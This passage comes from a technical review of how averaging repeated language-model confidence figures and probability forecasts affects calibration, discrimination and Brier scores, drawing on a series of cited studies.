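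$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q_j+b_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(q_j+b_j)+\sigma_u^2} \quad\text{and}\quad r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(b_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(b_j)+\sigma_u^2}$$

The raw correlation can also be far lower than the error correlation. If a model stated about 90% on every question, with a little noise, none of the variance in its estimates would lie between questions, so the raw correlation would be zero. The error correlation would still be close to 1 if the ideal probabilities varied widely.

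Unusually, this study had the real answers, so its published figures allow a rough calculation of the error correlation. The standard deviation was 16.2 points for the averaged scores and 17.6 for the CFOs' answers, and the scores explained 26.9% of the variance in the answers. This implies a shared error with a standard deviation of 16.5 points and noise of about 3.4 points per call. The noise is larger than the mean of 2.2 mainly because squaring gives more weight to a few prompts with wide scatter. The error correlation is then 272/(272 + 11), or 0.96 again.

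The error correlation matches the share of variance between survey responses only by coincidence. If the shared error were 5 points and the noise were the same, the error correlation would be 0.69, but the share of variance could still be 96%. The shared error here also includes whatever was unpredictable about each CFO's answer. Making three calls instead of one reduced the typical error only from about 17.2 points to 17.0.

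Overall scores in *Confidence Bench* differ little between runs, but a model's confidence on particular questions could still be unstable. Each Brier score averages 200 questions, so random changes on individual questions largely cancel. If those changes were independent, a standard deviation of 0.012 in the overall score would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.012 × √200, or about 0.17, in the squared error on a single question.

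### Changing the wording

Rewording the request for an answer usually has little effect on stated confidence, but rewording the request for confidence has a larger effect. Xia and colleagues tried ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the answers kept the same meaning, stated confidence had an average standard deviation of 1.4 points. They then tried seven ways of asking for confidence, with different scales, different words for "probability", and lists of phrases. The standard deviation was 8.7 points, and larger models tended to be more consistent.

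Rewording a question without changing its meaning can occasionally change a model's stated confidence a great deal. Across ten wordings of a question about the element with the symbol Ti, a large Mistral model gave equivalent answers but stated 100% confidence five times and 0% five times.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found the weakest agreement. It compared three formats in five small Qwen models: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass. The rank correlations between them were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, far below the minimum of 0.60 that the researchers had set in advance.

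In the third format, a model gained one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and scored zero for a pass. Answering has an expected score of 3*p* − 2, where *p* is the probability of being right, so passing makes sense only when *p* is below 67%. Yet the models passed in 27% of the cases where they had stated a confidence of 90% or more. The correlations are low partly because the numerical replies varied little, with 87% of them at 90 or higher.

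Other evidence suggests that stronger models are less sensitive to light rewording. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a score from 0 to 1 in two equivalent ways on 100 questions, and the scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Smaller shifts can still matter, since Meyer and colleagues found that equivalent prompts moved confidence enough to change decisions based on a cut-off.

Rewording the question doesn't necessarily remove bias either. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models that were 60 to 78 points too confident remained overconfident when asked for a percentage instead, and four out of five shifted by less than 10 points.

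### How this compares with asking a person twice

People usually remember their first answer, which pulls the second one towards it. Separate calls to a model don't have this anchoring because they have no memory of earlier replies. For the same reason, if the model and prompt are unchanged, the second call is on average as accurate as the first. In contrast, the Leuven students' second guesses were worse than their first, and the casino players' were better.

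Anchoring can return in fixed-answer re-asking and in requests for several estimates in one reply, where the model sees what it wrote earlier.

Separate calls still make correlated errors because they use the same weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine the model's responses) and usually the same prompt. If the training data led the model to a false belief, that belief affects every call. Meyer and colleagues found that separate attempts at trivia questions often repeat the same error. A person's two guesses also draw on the same knowledge, but different facts may come to mind each time.

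Over three weeks, a person forgets their first guess and may come to think of the question differently. A model's weights don't change between calls, so calling it again three weeks later is like calling it again immediately. If the later replies differ systematically, the company may have replaced the model, or a web search may have found new pages. Either would change the estimator or its information, which is different from forgetting a first guess.

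The people in Vul and Pashler's experiment also had to give a second answer that differed from their first. Repeated calls with the same prompt don't include that instruction, and a model that mostly outputs a few round numbers will often return the same figure.

Even when a model is told to play different people, its answers don't always vary as much as real people's do. Graham and colleagues had a model answer as individual CFOs. When they had no earlier answers from a CFO to put in the prompt, the standard deviation of the model's scores within a quarter was on average 26% of that of the real CFOs' scores. With earlier answers in the prompt, it was 90%.

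## Averaging confidence on questions with known answers

As the time-zone example showed, "the average confidence" can mean several things when a model's replies give different answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and exactly one is right. Three replies give A, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 90%, and two give B, with 80% and 85%. The majority answer is A, and the table shows six ways to calculate a confidence for it.

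| Rule | Result | What the figure estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five figures | 88% | How often the model's single replies are right |
| Mean of the three figures for A | 91.7% | How often A is right, going only by the replies that chose it |
| Agreement share | 60% | How often the model would choose A if asked again |
| Equal mix of the agreement share and the mean for A | 75.8% | No probability; it is a score for ranking answers |
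| Mean probability of A | 62% | The chance of A, going by all five replies |
| A's share of all stated confidence | 62.5% | How often the model would choose A, with confident replies counting for more |

The mean confidence across all five replies is 88%, which is too high whichever answer is right. If A is right, three of the five replies are correct, so accuracy is 60% and mean confidence is 28 points too high. If B is right, accuracy is 40% and the gap is 48 points. Averaging separately for each answer also gives figures that are too high. The means are 91.7% for A and 82.5% for B, which add up to 174%, but they should total no more than 100% because A and B can't both be right.

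The mean probability of A treats 80% for B as 20% for A, and 85% for B as 15% for A. Of the six, only this one averages five probabilities of the same event, so the Brier identity applies only to it. If A is right, the five squared errors average 0.277, while the squared error of the 62% mean is 0.144. But the conversion requires a question with only two options, and the time-zone question had more.

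Dividing the confidence stated for A by the total confidence stated across all replies works with any number of options. Xiong and colleagues used this rule in 2023, on models that are now several generations old, and later studies adopted it as a standard method. The result is the share of replies that choose A, with each reply weighted by its stated confidence. The rule's weakness is that it ignores how high the figures are overall. If all five replies choose A at 60%, the result is 100%, and it would still be 100% if every figure were halved.

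*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) leaves out the division and adds up the confidence for each answer, which gives 2.75 for A and 1.65 for B. Its method keeps sampling until the leading answer is far enough ahead of the runner-up, or until it reaches a maximum number of replies. These totals can't serve as probabilities because they grow with every reply, but the method uses them only to determine when to stop sampling.

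We can't determine from the five replies which rule is best calibrated. The agreement share is correct if majority answers with this kind of split are right 60% of the time, but the mean for A is much closer if they are right 90% of the time. Finding out how often they are right requires a set of questions with known answers.

### More samples and better discrimination

Del and colleagues tested three of these rules: the mean for the majority answer, the agreement share, and the equal mix of the two. They used gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, three open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The 17 tasks contained about 13,600 questions, mostly multiple-choice exam questions. Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers randomly drew one, two, five or eight of those replies to estimate how each rule would perform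 with fewer samples. The table shows the AUROC for each subject area, averaged over models and tasks.

| | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement share, 8 samples | Equal mix, 2 samples | Equal mix, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other STEM | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

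Averaging improved discrimination in all three areas. Outside mathematics, five samples gave nearly all of the gain (0.779 and 0.723). Combining the two signals helped more than adding samples, as two replies with an equal mix of both signals beat eight replies with either signal alone.

Simple arithmetic partly explains why two replies help so much. With two replies, the agreement share is either 100% or 50%, so a disagreement lowers the equal mix of agreement and stated confidence by 25 points. Stated confidence would have to fall by 50 points to have the same effect, and models rarely state figures that far apart. The mix therefore ranks nearly all questions with conflicting answers below those with matching answers, and orders the questions within each group by stated confidence. When Del and colleagues varied the weights, AUROC stayed about the same until the weight of one signal reached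 zero.

The large gain in mathematics comes partly from one small test, a set of 60 problems from AIME, an American school competition. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.664 to 0.817 on AIME and from 0.737 to 0.812 on average across the other two mathematics tasks. Leaving out AIME therefore reduces the average gain from 10 points to 7.5. One model, gpt-oss-20b, solved about 96% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, so its AUROC on that test depended on how two or three wrong answers ranked.

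With eight samples, the agreement share discriminated better than averaged stated confidence on AIME (AUROC 0.900 against 0.817) and law (0.668 against 0.594), and slightly better on physics and engineering. Averaging stated confidence helped least on law, where eight samples raised its AUROC only from 0.574 to 0.594. The models answered fewer than half of the law questions correctly.

All of these results concern discrimination, because Del and colleagues chose not to measure calibration. Averaging can greatly improve discrimination without improving calibration, especially when a model uses only a few round numbers. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it states 95% confidence for nine out of ten right answers and half of the wrong ones, and 90% for the rest. A single estimate has an AUROC of 0.70, because many right and wrong answers tie. If the estimates for each question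 vary in the same proportions when it is repeated, their average approaches 94.5% for every right answer and 92.5% for every wrong one, which gives a perfect AUROC of 1. But mean confidence stays at 93.5% when accuracy is 50%, and the Brier score falls only from 0.4298 to 0.4293.

Full re-answering can also reduce overconfidence by improving accuracy, since a majority vote can produce better answers. With eight samples instead of one, accuracy in Del and colleagues' experiment rose from 89.6% to 91.9% in mathematics, from 79.1% to 81.0% in other STEM subjects, and from 65.9% to 67.7% in the humanities. If mean confidence had stayed the same, the models would have been about two percentage points less overconfident. But discarding the minority replies can also raise mean confidence, from 88% to 91.7% in the example with A and B, so overconfidence could rise or fall overall.

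### When agreement is the better guide

An earlier comparison by Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, favoured agreement over stated confidence. They took 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4 on nine sets of reasoning problems. For three OpenAI models, they compared the agreement share with the confidence the model stated, either as a percentage or in words such as "almost certain". The table shows the mean Brier scores.

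| | Agreement share | Stated percentage | Stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.221 | 0.273 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.181 | 0.154 |

The agreement share was calculated from 40 replies, whereas the stated confidence was the model's rating of its own output. Part of the agreement share's advantage may therefore come from the number of samples. But averaging stated confidence removes only noise, which is usually too small to explain GPT-4's gap of 0.06. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the Brier score.

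The choice of measure explains some of the conflict with Del and colleagues' results. AUROC depends only on how the confidence figures rank the answers, while the Brier score also depends on the size of the figures. When a model's replies split three to two, the agreement share is 60%, but the model's stated confidence may still be around 90%. If such answers are often wrong, the agreement share gets a much better Brier score, even if stated confidence ranks the answers equally well.

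The measure can't be the whole explanation, because Lyu and colleagues also tested discrimination, or how well each method separates right from wrong answers. They chose each method's best cut-off on one set of questions and applied it to another, so the original scale is largely irrelevant. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, agreement-based methods scored more than twice as high as stated confidence. Del and colleagues also used GSM8K but found the opposite, with an AUROC of 0.775 for averaged stated confidence and 0.707 for the agreement share.

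The type of model probably accounts for much of this reversal. Lyu and colleagues' models predate the spread of reasoning models. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with long and short reasoning at equal compute. With long reasoning, agreement was a markedly weaker signal, while stated confidence remained strong. Del and colleagues' three models were right on about 94% of the GSM8K problems in a single attempt. A model this reliable gives the same answer on most repeats, so many questions tie at 100% agreement and can't be ranked by it. Agreement also can't reveal a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

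Lyu and colleagues tried two other ways of turning a set of answers into a confidence figure. One subtracts the share of the second most common answer from the share of the most common. The other uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over the options. For the five replies with A and B, the first gives 60 − 40 = 20% and the second gives 3%. Neither can be the probability of A, since 20% for A would imply 80% for B, the less popular answer. Even so, both had slightly better Brier scores than the agreement share for GPT-4 (0.114 and 0.116) and clearly better ones for GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.207 and 0.205). Subtracting the runner-up's share can only lower the figure, so the better scores suggest that the agreement share was too high for these models and that the subtraction crudely recalibrated it.

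### Why agreement needs more samples

The agreement share, meaning the share of replies that give the majority answer, is badly overconfident with few samples because whichever answer happens to lead counts as the majority. With one reply, it is always 100%. If a model chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, the expected agreement share is 76% with three replies, 70% with five and 62% with twenty.

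Lyu and colleagues varied the number of replies sampled from GPT-3.5 Turbo. On three of four datasets, the Brier score improved sharply over the first three to five replies and levelled off after 15 to 20. Some improvement was inevitable, because a method that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to the model's error rate.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) plots ECE against the number of samples for models that answer questions about medical images. It measures confidence as a frequency across samples rather than as an average of stated confidence estimates. For each question, the researchers took the frequency from a full run of 20 or 100 samples and simulated what smaller runs would have given. ECE fell steadily as the number of samples grew, and 10 to 20 samples were enough for stable results. The simulation kept the expected confidence on each question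 the same at all sample sizes, so the improvement came entirely from reduced noise. The simulation also left out the upward bias that comes from picking the majority answer in a small sample.

Unlike agreement between replies, stated confidence has little noise even in a single reply, but its bias can be large. If the true frequency of an answer is 80%, its observed frequency has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points with one reply and 13 points with ten. It would take 64 replies to reach a standard deviation of 5 points, which a single stated figure might already have. Curves that show agreement improving over 10 or 20 samples are therefore weak evidence of how much stated confidence would improve with the same number.

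### Calibration and the number of averaged figures

Little published evidence shows how ECE changes as more stated confidence figures are averaged. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, using the Brier score. They trained a small Qwen model with a reward of one point for a right answer, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. The model writes its answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then a confidence figure. To test averaging, they kept the answer fixed, had the model write several new analyses, and averaged the resulting confidence figures.

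The Brier score, averaged over seven datasets, fell modestly as the number of analyses grew. Damani and colleagues explain that the model's confidence in a given answer varied little on most questions, so averaging had little effect. They describe the result as better calibration, but the Brier identity guarantees an expected improvement of this kind whenever the answer is fixed and the confidence estimates vary, and averaging can't have changed mean overconfidence.

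Training had a much larger effect. Two models were trained on questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. On HotpotQA, the model trained only to give right answers had an ECE of 0.37, while the model trained with the confidence term had an ECE of 0.03. On six other datasets, their ECEs were 0.46 and 0.21, so even the second model had considerable calibration error on unfamiliar datasets.

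Damani and colleagues also added up the mean confidence for each different answer to a question, as in the calculation that gave 174%. When only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. For the model trained with the confidence term, the totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but were too high on other datasets. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research that found the same problem when a model lists several candidate answers at once. Averaging can't bring such totals down, because the mean for each answer is already an average.

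Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, measured ECE and Brier scores on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, using up to 16 samples. They tested each answer's share of all stated confidence instead of a plain mean. More samples generally gave better confidence estimates, but weighting replies by their stated confidence gave worse results than the agreement share, which counts all replies equally. This is possibly because the calculation cancels out the overall level of stated confidence and leaves only the relative differences between replies. If those differences carry little information, the weights mostly add noise.

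The same weights can still help choose an answer. With Damani and colleagues' trained model, weighting votes by stated confidence produced more accurate answers than taking a plain majority vote or picking the single most confident reply. This doesn't contradict the other result, because that model had learned to state useful confidence figures and the test measured the accuracy of its answers.

Wang and colleagues got better results by asking for a probability for every possible answer, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. On multiple-choice questions, this reduced GPT-4.1's ECE in single replies from 0.263 to 0.136. With repeated sampling on MMLU-Pro, the method matched the best Brier score of the strongest competing method with about a sixth of the compute. It also resolves the ambiguity in the example with A and B, because one can average the probabilities for each option across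 replies and apply the Brier identity to each option. The method worked less well on competition mathematics, where a model works towards one result and has few plausible alternatives to list. For a small Qwen model, it raised the Brier score there from 0.240 to 0.298.

A model's habit of stating only a few high figures sets a limit to what repeated sampling can achieve. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) works this out for the best of several samples. Let *m* be the chance that a single figure falls within a distance *δ* of the correct probability. The chance that at least one of *G* independent samples does so is

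$$1-(1-m)^G$$

If *m* is 1%, eight samples include such a figure only 7.7% of the time. When they don't, even the closest figure has an expected Brier score at least *δ*² worse than that of the correct probability. An average can do better than the closest sample if the figures lie on both sides of the correct value. If they are all too high, their average is too high as well. For example, if a model states 85%, 90% or 95% for answers that are right 60% of the time, the average is at least 25 points too high.

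Repeating the question may not reveal much that only the model knows about its own accuracy either. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), researchers asked models a yes-or-no question about their confidence 20 times at a high temperature and used the share of "yes" replies to predict whether the model would be right. They also trained a separate classifier to predict this from text, such as the question and the model's reasoning about its confidence. The classifier matched or beat the 20 repeated judgments on three of six benchmarks. On those three, an outside observer could apparently get much of the same information, for instance because some questions look harder than others.

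### Repeated numerical estimates

Several experiments have averaged a model's repeated estimates of a quantity, which shows more directly how much its errors cancel. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten models questions such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup. They took 30 samples per question at temperature 1 and compared the median, the most common answer and the mean with a single reply at temperature 0. The table shows the average error on 15 such questions, as a multiple of the true value, for three of the models and a group of people.

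| | Median | Most common answer | Mean | One reply at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4 (preview version) | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| People | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |

The median was the best method, or tied for best, for every model on all three sets of questions that Chuang and colleagues used. The mean did badly because a few absurdly large replies can dominate it. This is much less of a risk with confidence estimates, which can't exceed 100%. The median also did well only relative to the other methods. GPT-4's median had an error of exactly 1.00, the same as answering zero to every question.

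The median removed the effect of extreme replies but not the errors that most replies shared. When the models predicted Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each US state in 2024, the median was the most accurate method, but its predictions were still biased towards the Democrats overall. In a test on the 2025 German election, the models did less well and the median's advantage was less consistent.

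Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, ran a similar test on newer models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each made 30 separate estimates on eight tasks. Five were Fermi questions, such as the cost of rebuilding the New York subway, and three were business forecasts based on past figures, with the company's name withheld. The test also measured confidence by having the model give, with every estimate, a range it considered 90% likely to contain the true value.

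The mean of several estimates never has a larger absolute error than the estimates have on average, so the interesting result is how much averaging reduces the error. The table gives the median reduction across the eight tasks, calculated from Brenne and Meske's figures, and how often the ranges contained the true value.

| | Error reduction from averaging 30 estimates | Single ranges containing the true value | Averaged ranges containing the true value |
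|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 74% | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 54% | 5 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 66% | 6 of 8 |

Averaging helped Gemini most, mainly because its estimates often fell on both sides of the true value. Claude's estimates tended to err in the same direction. When Claude predicted an online retailer's average share price in 2024, averaging left the error unchanged at 22.55% because all of the estimates were too low. Müller-Trede's students had the same problem when they guessed distances twice.

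Outliers raised Gemini's mean estimate on the subway question to about $2.3 trillion, an error of 403% against the reference answer of $450 billion. Using the median, $1.05 trillion, would have reduced the error only to 133%, because most of the estimates were too high.

The ranges are the closest thing in this experiment to verbalized confidence. All three models were overconfident, since ranges meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time did so only 54% to 74% of the time. The ranges were still somewhat informative, because wider ones tended to go with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57). Brenne and Meske caution that this relationship may partly reflect differences in difficulty between the tasks.

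Brenne and Meske combined the ranges by averaging the 30 lower limits and the 30 upper limits. The averaged ranges contained the true value in 17 of 24 cases, or 71%, compared with 65% for single ranges. The comparison covers only eight tasks, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Averaging the limits makes the centre of the range less variable, but the averaged range is always as wide as the mean single range. Ranges that are too narrow therefore stay too narrow on average. Averaging whole probability distributions, as Hora did with human experts, would have produced wider ranges wherever the model's estimates disagreed.

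## Averaging repeated probability forecasts

One question in a 2025 forecasting tournament was whether the chat company Discord would announce plans for a stock-market listing before July. If a model says 15% in one run and 35% in another, both figures are probabilities of the same event, and so is their mean of 25%. The forecasts can be averaged without first picking a majority answer or working out what confidence in one answer implies about another. This makes forecasting the cleanest test of averaging, because the Brier identity applies to every question and a better score can only come from better probabilities, not from a change of answer. If the outcome becomes known only after the model's training data end, the model also can't have memorised it.

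### What happens in a run

In Alur and colleagues' system, several copies of a model work on the same question separately. Each copy searches a news database, uses the results to choose its next search, and finally gives a probability. The simplest way to combine these probabilities is to take their mean. Alur and colleagues say single runs are unstable because a run may miss an important article, rely too heavily on the wrong base rate (how often such events usually happen), or produce an odd estimate by chance.

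The WorldAtlas forecasts show how much the probability can change within a single run. Murphy's system starts at 50% and takes up to ten steps, revising a probability and a written summary of the evidence as it goes. In the run that ended at 28%, the forecast dropped to 5% after the first search, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 65% when the model found the presidential order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label. The forecast stayed there for seven more steps, then fell 37 points at the end without any new search result, when the model connected two things it had already read about the site's maps. Runs can therefore differ in how the model interprets its evidence as well as in what evidence it finds.

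Averaging is common among people who build automated forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 86% of the winners of an autumn 2025 tournament for such systems combined several forecasts. That figure alone is better evidence that averaging is popular than that it helps, since the losing entrants may have averaged just as often.

In some experiments, every run gets the same news text, so the runs can differ only in their reasoning. In others, the search is repeated for each run, so the runs can also find different facts.

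### Gains in accuracy

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, repeated the whole forecasting process, including the web search. They used ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and from data series such as share prices. GPT-5.1 with web search answered 243 market questions and 1,344 data questions, all published between May and July 2026, after the model's training data ended. With the two groups weighted equally, averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.1517 to 0.1417.

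We can use this result to estimate the scores for other numbers of runs. If the runs are independent given the question, averaging ten of them removes nine tenths of the noise variance. The noise variance of a single run is then 0.0100/0.9 = 0.0111, a standard deviation of about 10.5 percentage points. We used that estimate to calculate the scores below for two, five and unlimited runs.

| Runs averaged | Brier score |
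|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1517 (measured) |
| 2 | 0.1461 |
| 5 | 0.1428 |
| 10 | 0.1417 (measured) |
| No limit | 0.1406 |

Averaging two runs achieves half of the total possible gain from averaging, and averaging five achieves four fifths. About 93% of the single-run score would remain with any number of runs. Part of that remainder comes from the unpredictability of the events, which no forecaster could remove.

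Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy and coherence but not calibration. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful experiment on calibration, reported in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained five versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to forecast news events, each with a different scoring rule as its reward. All five rules are "proper", meaning that they reward honesty as the Brier score does, but they weight errors differently. For example, Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. The five trained versions and the original model each forecast each of 965 questions five times at a temperature of 1, with the same news summaries in every run.

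The table compares a single forecast with the combined one in both experiments.

| Forecaster | Runs combined | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with search | Mean of 10 | 0.152 → 0.142 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained | Median of 5 | 0.187 → 0.179 | 0.110 → 0.107 | 0.729 → 0.742 |
| Trained with the log score | Median of 5 | 0.167 → 0.163 | 0.042 → 0.047 | 0.743 → 0.752 |
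| Trained with the Brier score | Median of 5 | 0.166 → 0.161 | 0.065 → 0.060 | 0.756 → 0.771 |
| Trained with the spherical score | Median of 5 | 0.165 → 0.165 | 0.055 → 0.059 | 0.744 → 0.747 |
| Trained with Beta(8,8) | Median of 5 | 0.173 → 0.170 | 0.095 → 0.096 | 0.726 → 0.749 |
| Trained with Beta(2,8) | Median of 5 | 0.165 → 0.165 | 0.040 → 0.046 | 0.744 → 0.749 |

Compared with a single run, combining five forecasts improved the Brier score and discrimination of all six models, though two of the Brier gains were below 0.001. Calibration got worse in four models and better in two. A single run is a rather noisy baseline, but Turtel and colleagues also scored all five forecasts for each question together, which gives a steadier one. Against that baseline, the median forecast lowered the Brier score by 0.0073 for the untrained model and by 0.0026 to 0.0038 for the trained ones. Expected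 calibration error (ECE) was worse in all five trained models and better in the untrained one.

None of these changes in ECE exceeds 0.007, so none is convincing alone, but the pattern fits the theorem that averaging well-calibrated forecasts makes them miscalibrated. The least calibrated models kept nearly all of their miscalibration, as expected if the error is the same in every run. Most of the improvement in the Brier score therefore came from better discrimination.

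### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model that splits differences in the Brier score into bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is variation in the forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is variation that doesn't. They applied the split to the difference between each trained model and the untrained one, so it doesn't measure the gain from averaging five runs instead of using one, but it helps explain which errors averaging could reduce.

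In all five trained models, reduced bias was the largest source of improvement, lowering the Brier score by between 3.7% and 6.6% of the untrained model's score. Averaging repeated forecasts from the untrained model could not have produced this reduction, because averaging does not change mean bias.

The models trained with the log and Brier scores were almost equally accurate, but for different reasons. Lower noise contributed 2.6% for the log-trained model and 0.4% for the Brier-trained model, while better information contributed 1.3% and 3.7%. A noisier forecaster should gain more from repetition, and against the steadier baseline, the median did help the Brier-trained model more (0.0038 versus 0.0026). But the Beta(8,8) model, the noisiest of the five, gained only 0.0030. This is probably because "noise" here means any variation unrelated to the outcome, including errors that a model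 repeats in every run on a question. Averaging removes only the part that changes between runs.

Reducing noise within each run can be better than averaging it away afterwards. Murphy compared a system that accumulated search results with one that also kept a structured summary. On market questions, the summary reduced the average standard deviation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. By the Brier identity, averaging could then improve the score by only about a tenth as much. Yet the Brier score of the five-run mean improved from about 0.045 to 0.025 (converted from the index Murphy uses). Both versions saw the market price, which helps explain the low scores. GPT-5.4 did not benefit from the summary, and its runs became slightly more scattered.

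Aitchison and colleagues have less direct evidence for their warning about further forecasts from the same model. They collected three runs from each of five models on 113 questions, with the research done in advance, and tried 101 ways of dividing five votes among the models. Each model's vote was the mean of its three runs, so a second vote gave the model more weight without adding a run. They also allowed no model more than three votes, so the best combination had to include more than one model. The experiment shows which models complement one another, but it does not measure how much a second run from one model improves the forecast.

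### Why coherence improves more than accuracy

Yuan and colleagues mainly studied whether forecasts for related events are consistent. For each original question, they had another model write up to three kinds of related questions, about the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%, so the second event can't be less likely than the first. GPT-5.1 forecast each event without access to its forecasts for the others.

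| Measure | One run | Mean of ten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite: squared gap between their sum and 100% | 0.0468 | 0.0112 | −76% |
| Complete set of alternatives: squared gap between their sum and 100% | 0.2237 | 0.1763 | −21% |
| Chain of events: average size of wrongly ordered steps | 0.0186 | 0.0086 | −53% |
| Brier score | 0.1517 | 0.1417 | −7% |

The sum of the probabilities for an event and its opposite typically differed from 100% by 22 percentage points in single runs and by 11 after averaging. For complete sets of alternatives, the typical difference fell only from 47 points to 42.

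The split between shared error and sampling noise explains why the first figure improved so much more than accuracy did. The ideal probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, so with *b* for shared error and *u* for noise, as before, the gap in a single run is

$$p_{E} + p_{\text{not }E} - 1 = (b_{E} + b_{\text{not }E}) + (u_{E} + u_{\text{not }E})$$

A model can make the same large error in every run and still be coherent, meaning that its probabilities for an event and its opposite sum to 100%. If the right probability is 60% and the model gives 80% for the event and 20% for its opposite in every run, the errors are +20 and −20 points, which cancel in the sum but not in the Brier score. When the sum does differ from 100%, much of the difference is noise, which averaging removes.

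The calculation used for the Brier score also gives a rough size for each part. Noise accounted for about 85% of the squared gap between an event and its opposite, but only about 24% of the gap in complete sets of alternatives and 7% of the Brier score. Shared errors have a larger effect in a set of alternatives because they may all be in the same direction. If a model gives each of five alternatives a probability of 30% in every run, the total is 150%, and averaging a thousand runs won't change it. Damani and colleagues' models had a similar problem with the total confidence in different answers to one question.

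Making the forecasts consistent doesn't guarantee better accuracy either. When Yuan and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 each group of related forecasts and told it to make them consistent, it met every condition, but the Brier score of the original questions got 4% worse. Making the smallest changes that removed all the contradictions improved the score by 2.8%, less than half as much as averaging ten runs. In one of their examples, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. This improves both forecasts if the right figures were 50% and 40%, but if they were 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast less accurate.

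### Do separate searches call for extremizing?

Model runs that search separately may find different facts, like forecasters with separate clues, and their average may then need extremizing. The average doesn't need it if all the runs find the same article. The probabilities alone don't show which has happened, but a search system can record what each run read.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, use such information within a single forecast. Their system turns news into chains of causes that lead to an outcome and gives each chain a strength between 0 and 1. It combines chains that point the same way by multiplying the chances that each one fails:

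$$1 - (1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k)$$

Two chains that each have a strength of 0.5 combine to give 0.75, but if both rest on the same report, the combined strength should stay at 0.5. The system therefore compares the chains' links and discards any chain that overlaps too much with a stronger one on the same side. With DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model, removing this whole step, including the formula, raised ECE on all eight sets of questions, from 0.081 to 0.104 on average. The experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from removing the overlap check. A similar check on the sources of repeated runs could help determine how much to extremize their average, with a large adjustment if the runs agree for different reasons and a small one if they all cite the same article.

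The evidence on extremizing model forecasts is mixed. Alur and colleagues found that models give probabilities too close to 50%, for example 60% when about 85% would be right, and that simple extremizing often brings large gains. They attribute this to training with human feedback. Their usual correction raises the odds to the power √3 (about 1.73), which turns 80% into 92%. But when Yuan and colleagues applied the same correction to GPT-5.1, its Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

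The correction also caused a 61% increase in the squared gap between 100% and the sum of the forecasts for an event and its opposite. For example, it changes forecasts of 70% and 40% to 81% and 33%, raising their sum from 110% to 114%. Forecasts that already sum to 100%, such as 70% and 30%, still do after the correction, because it moves both the same distance away from 50%.

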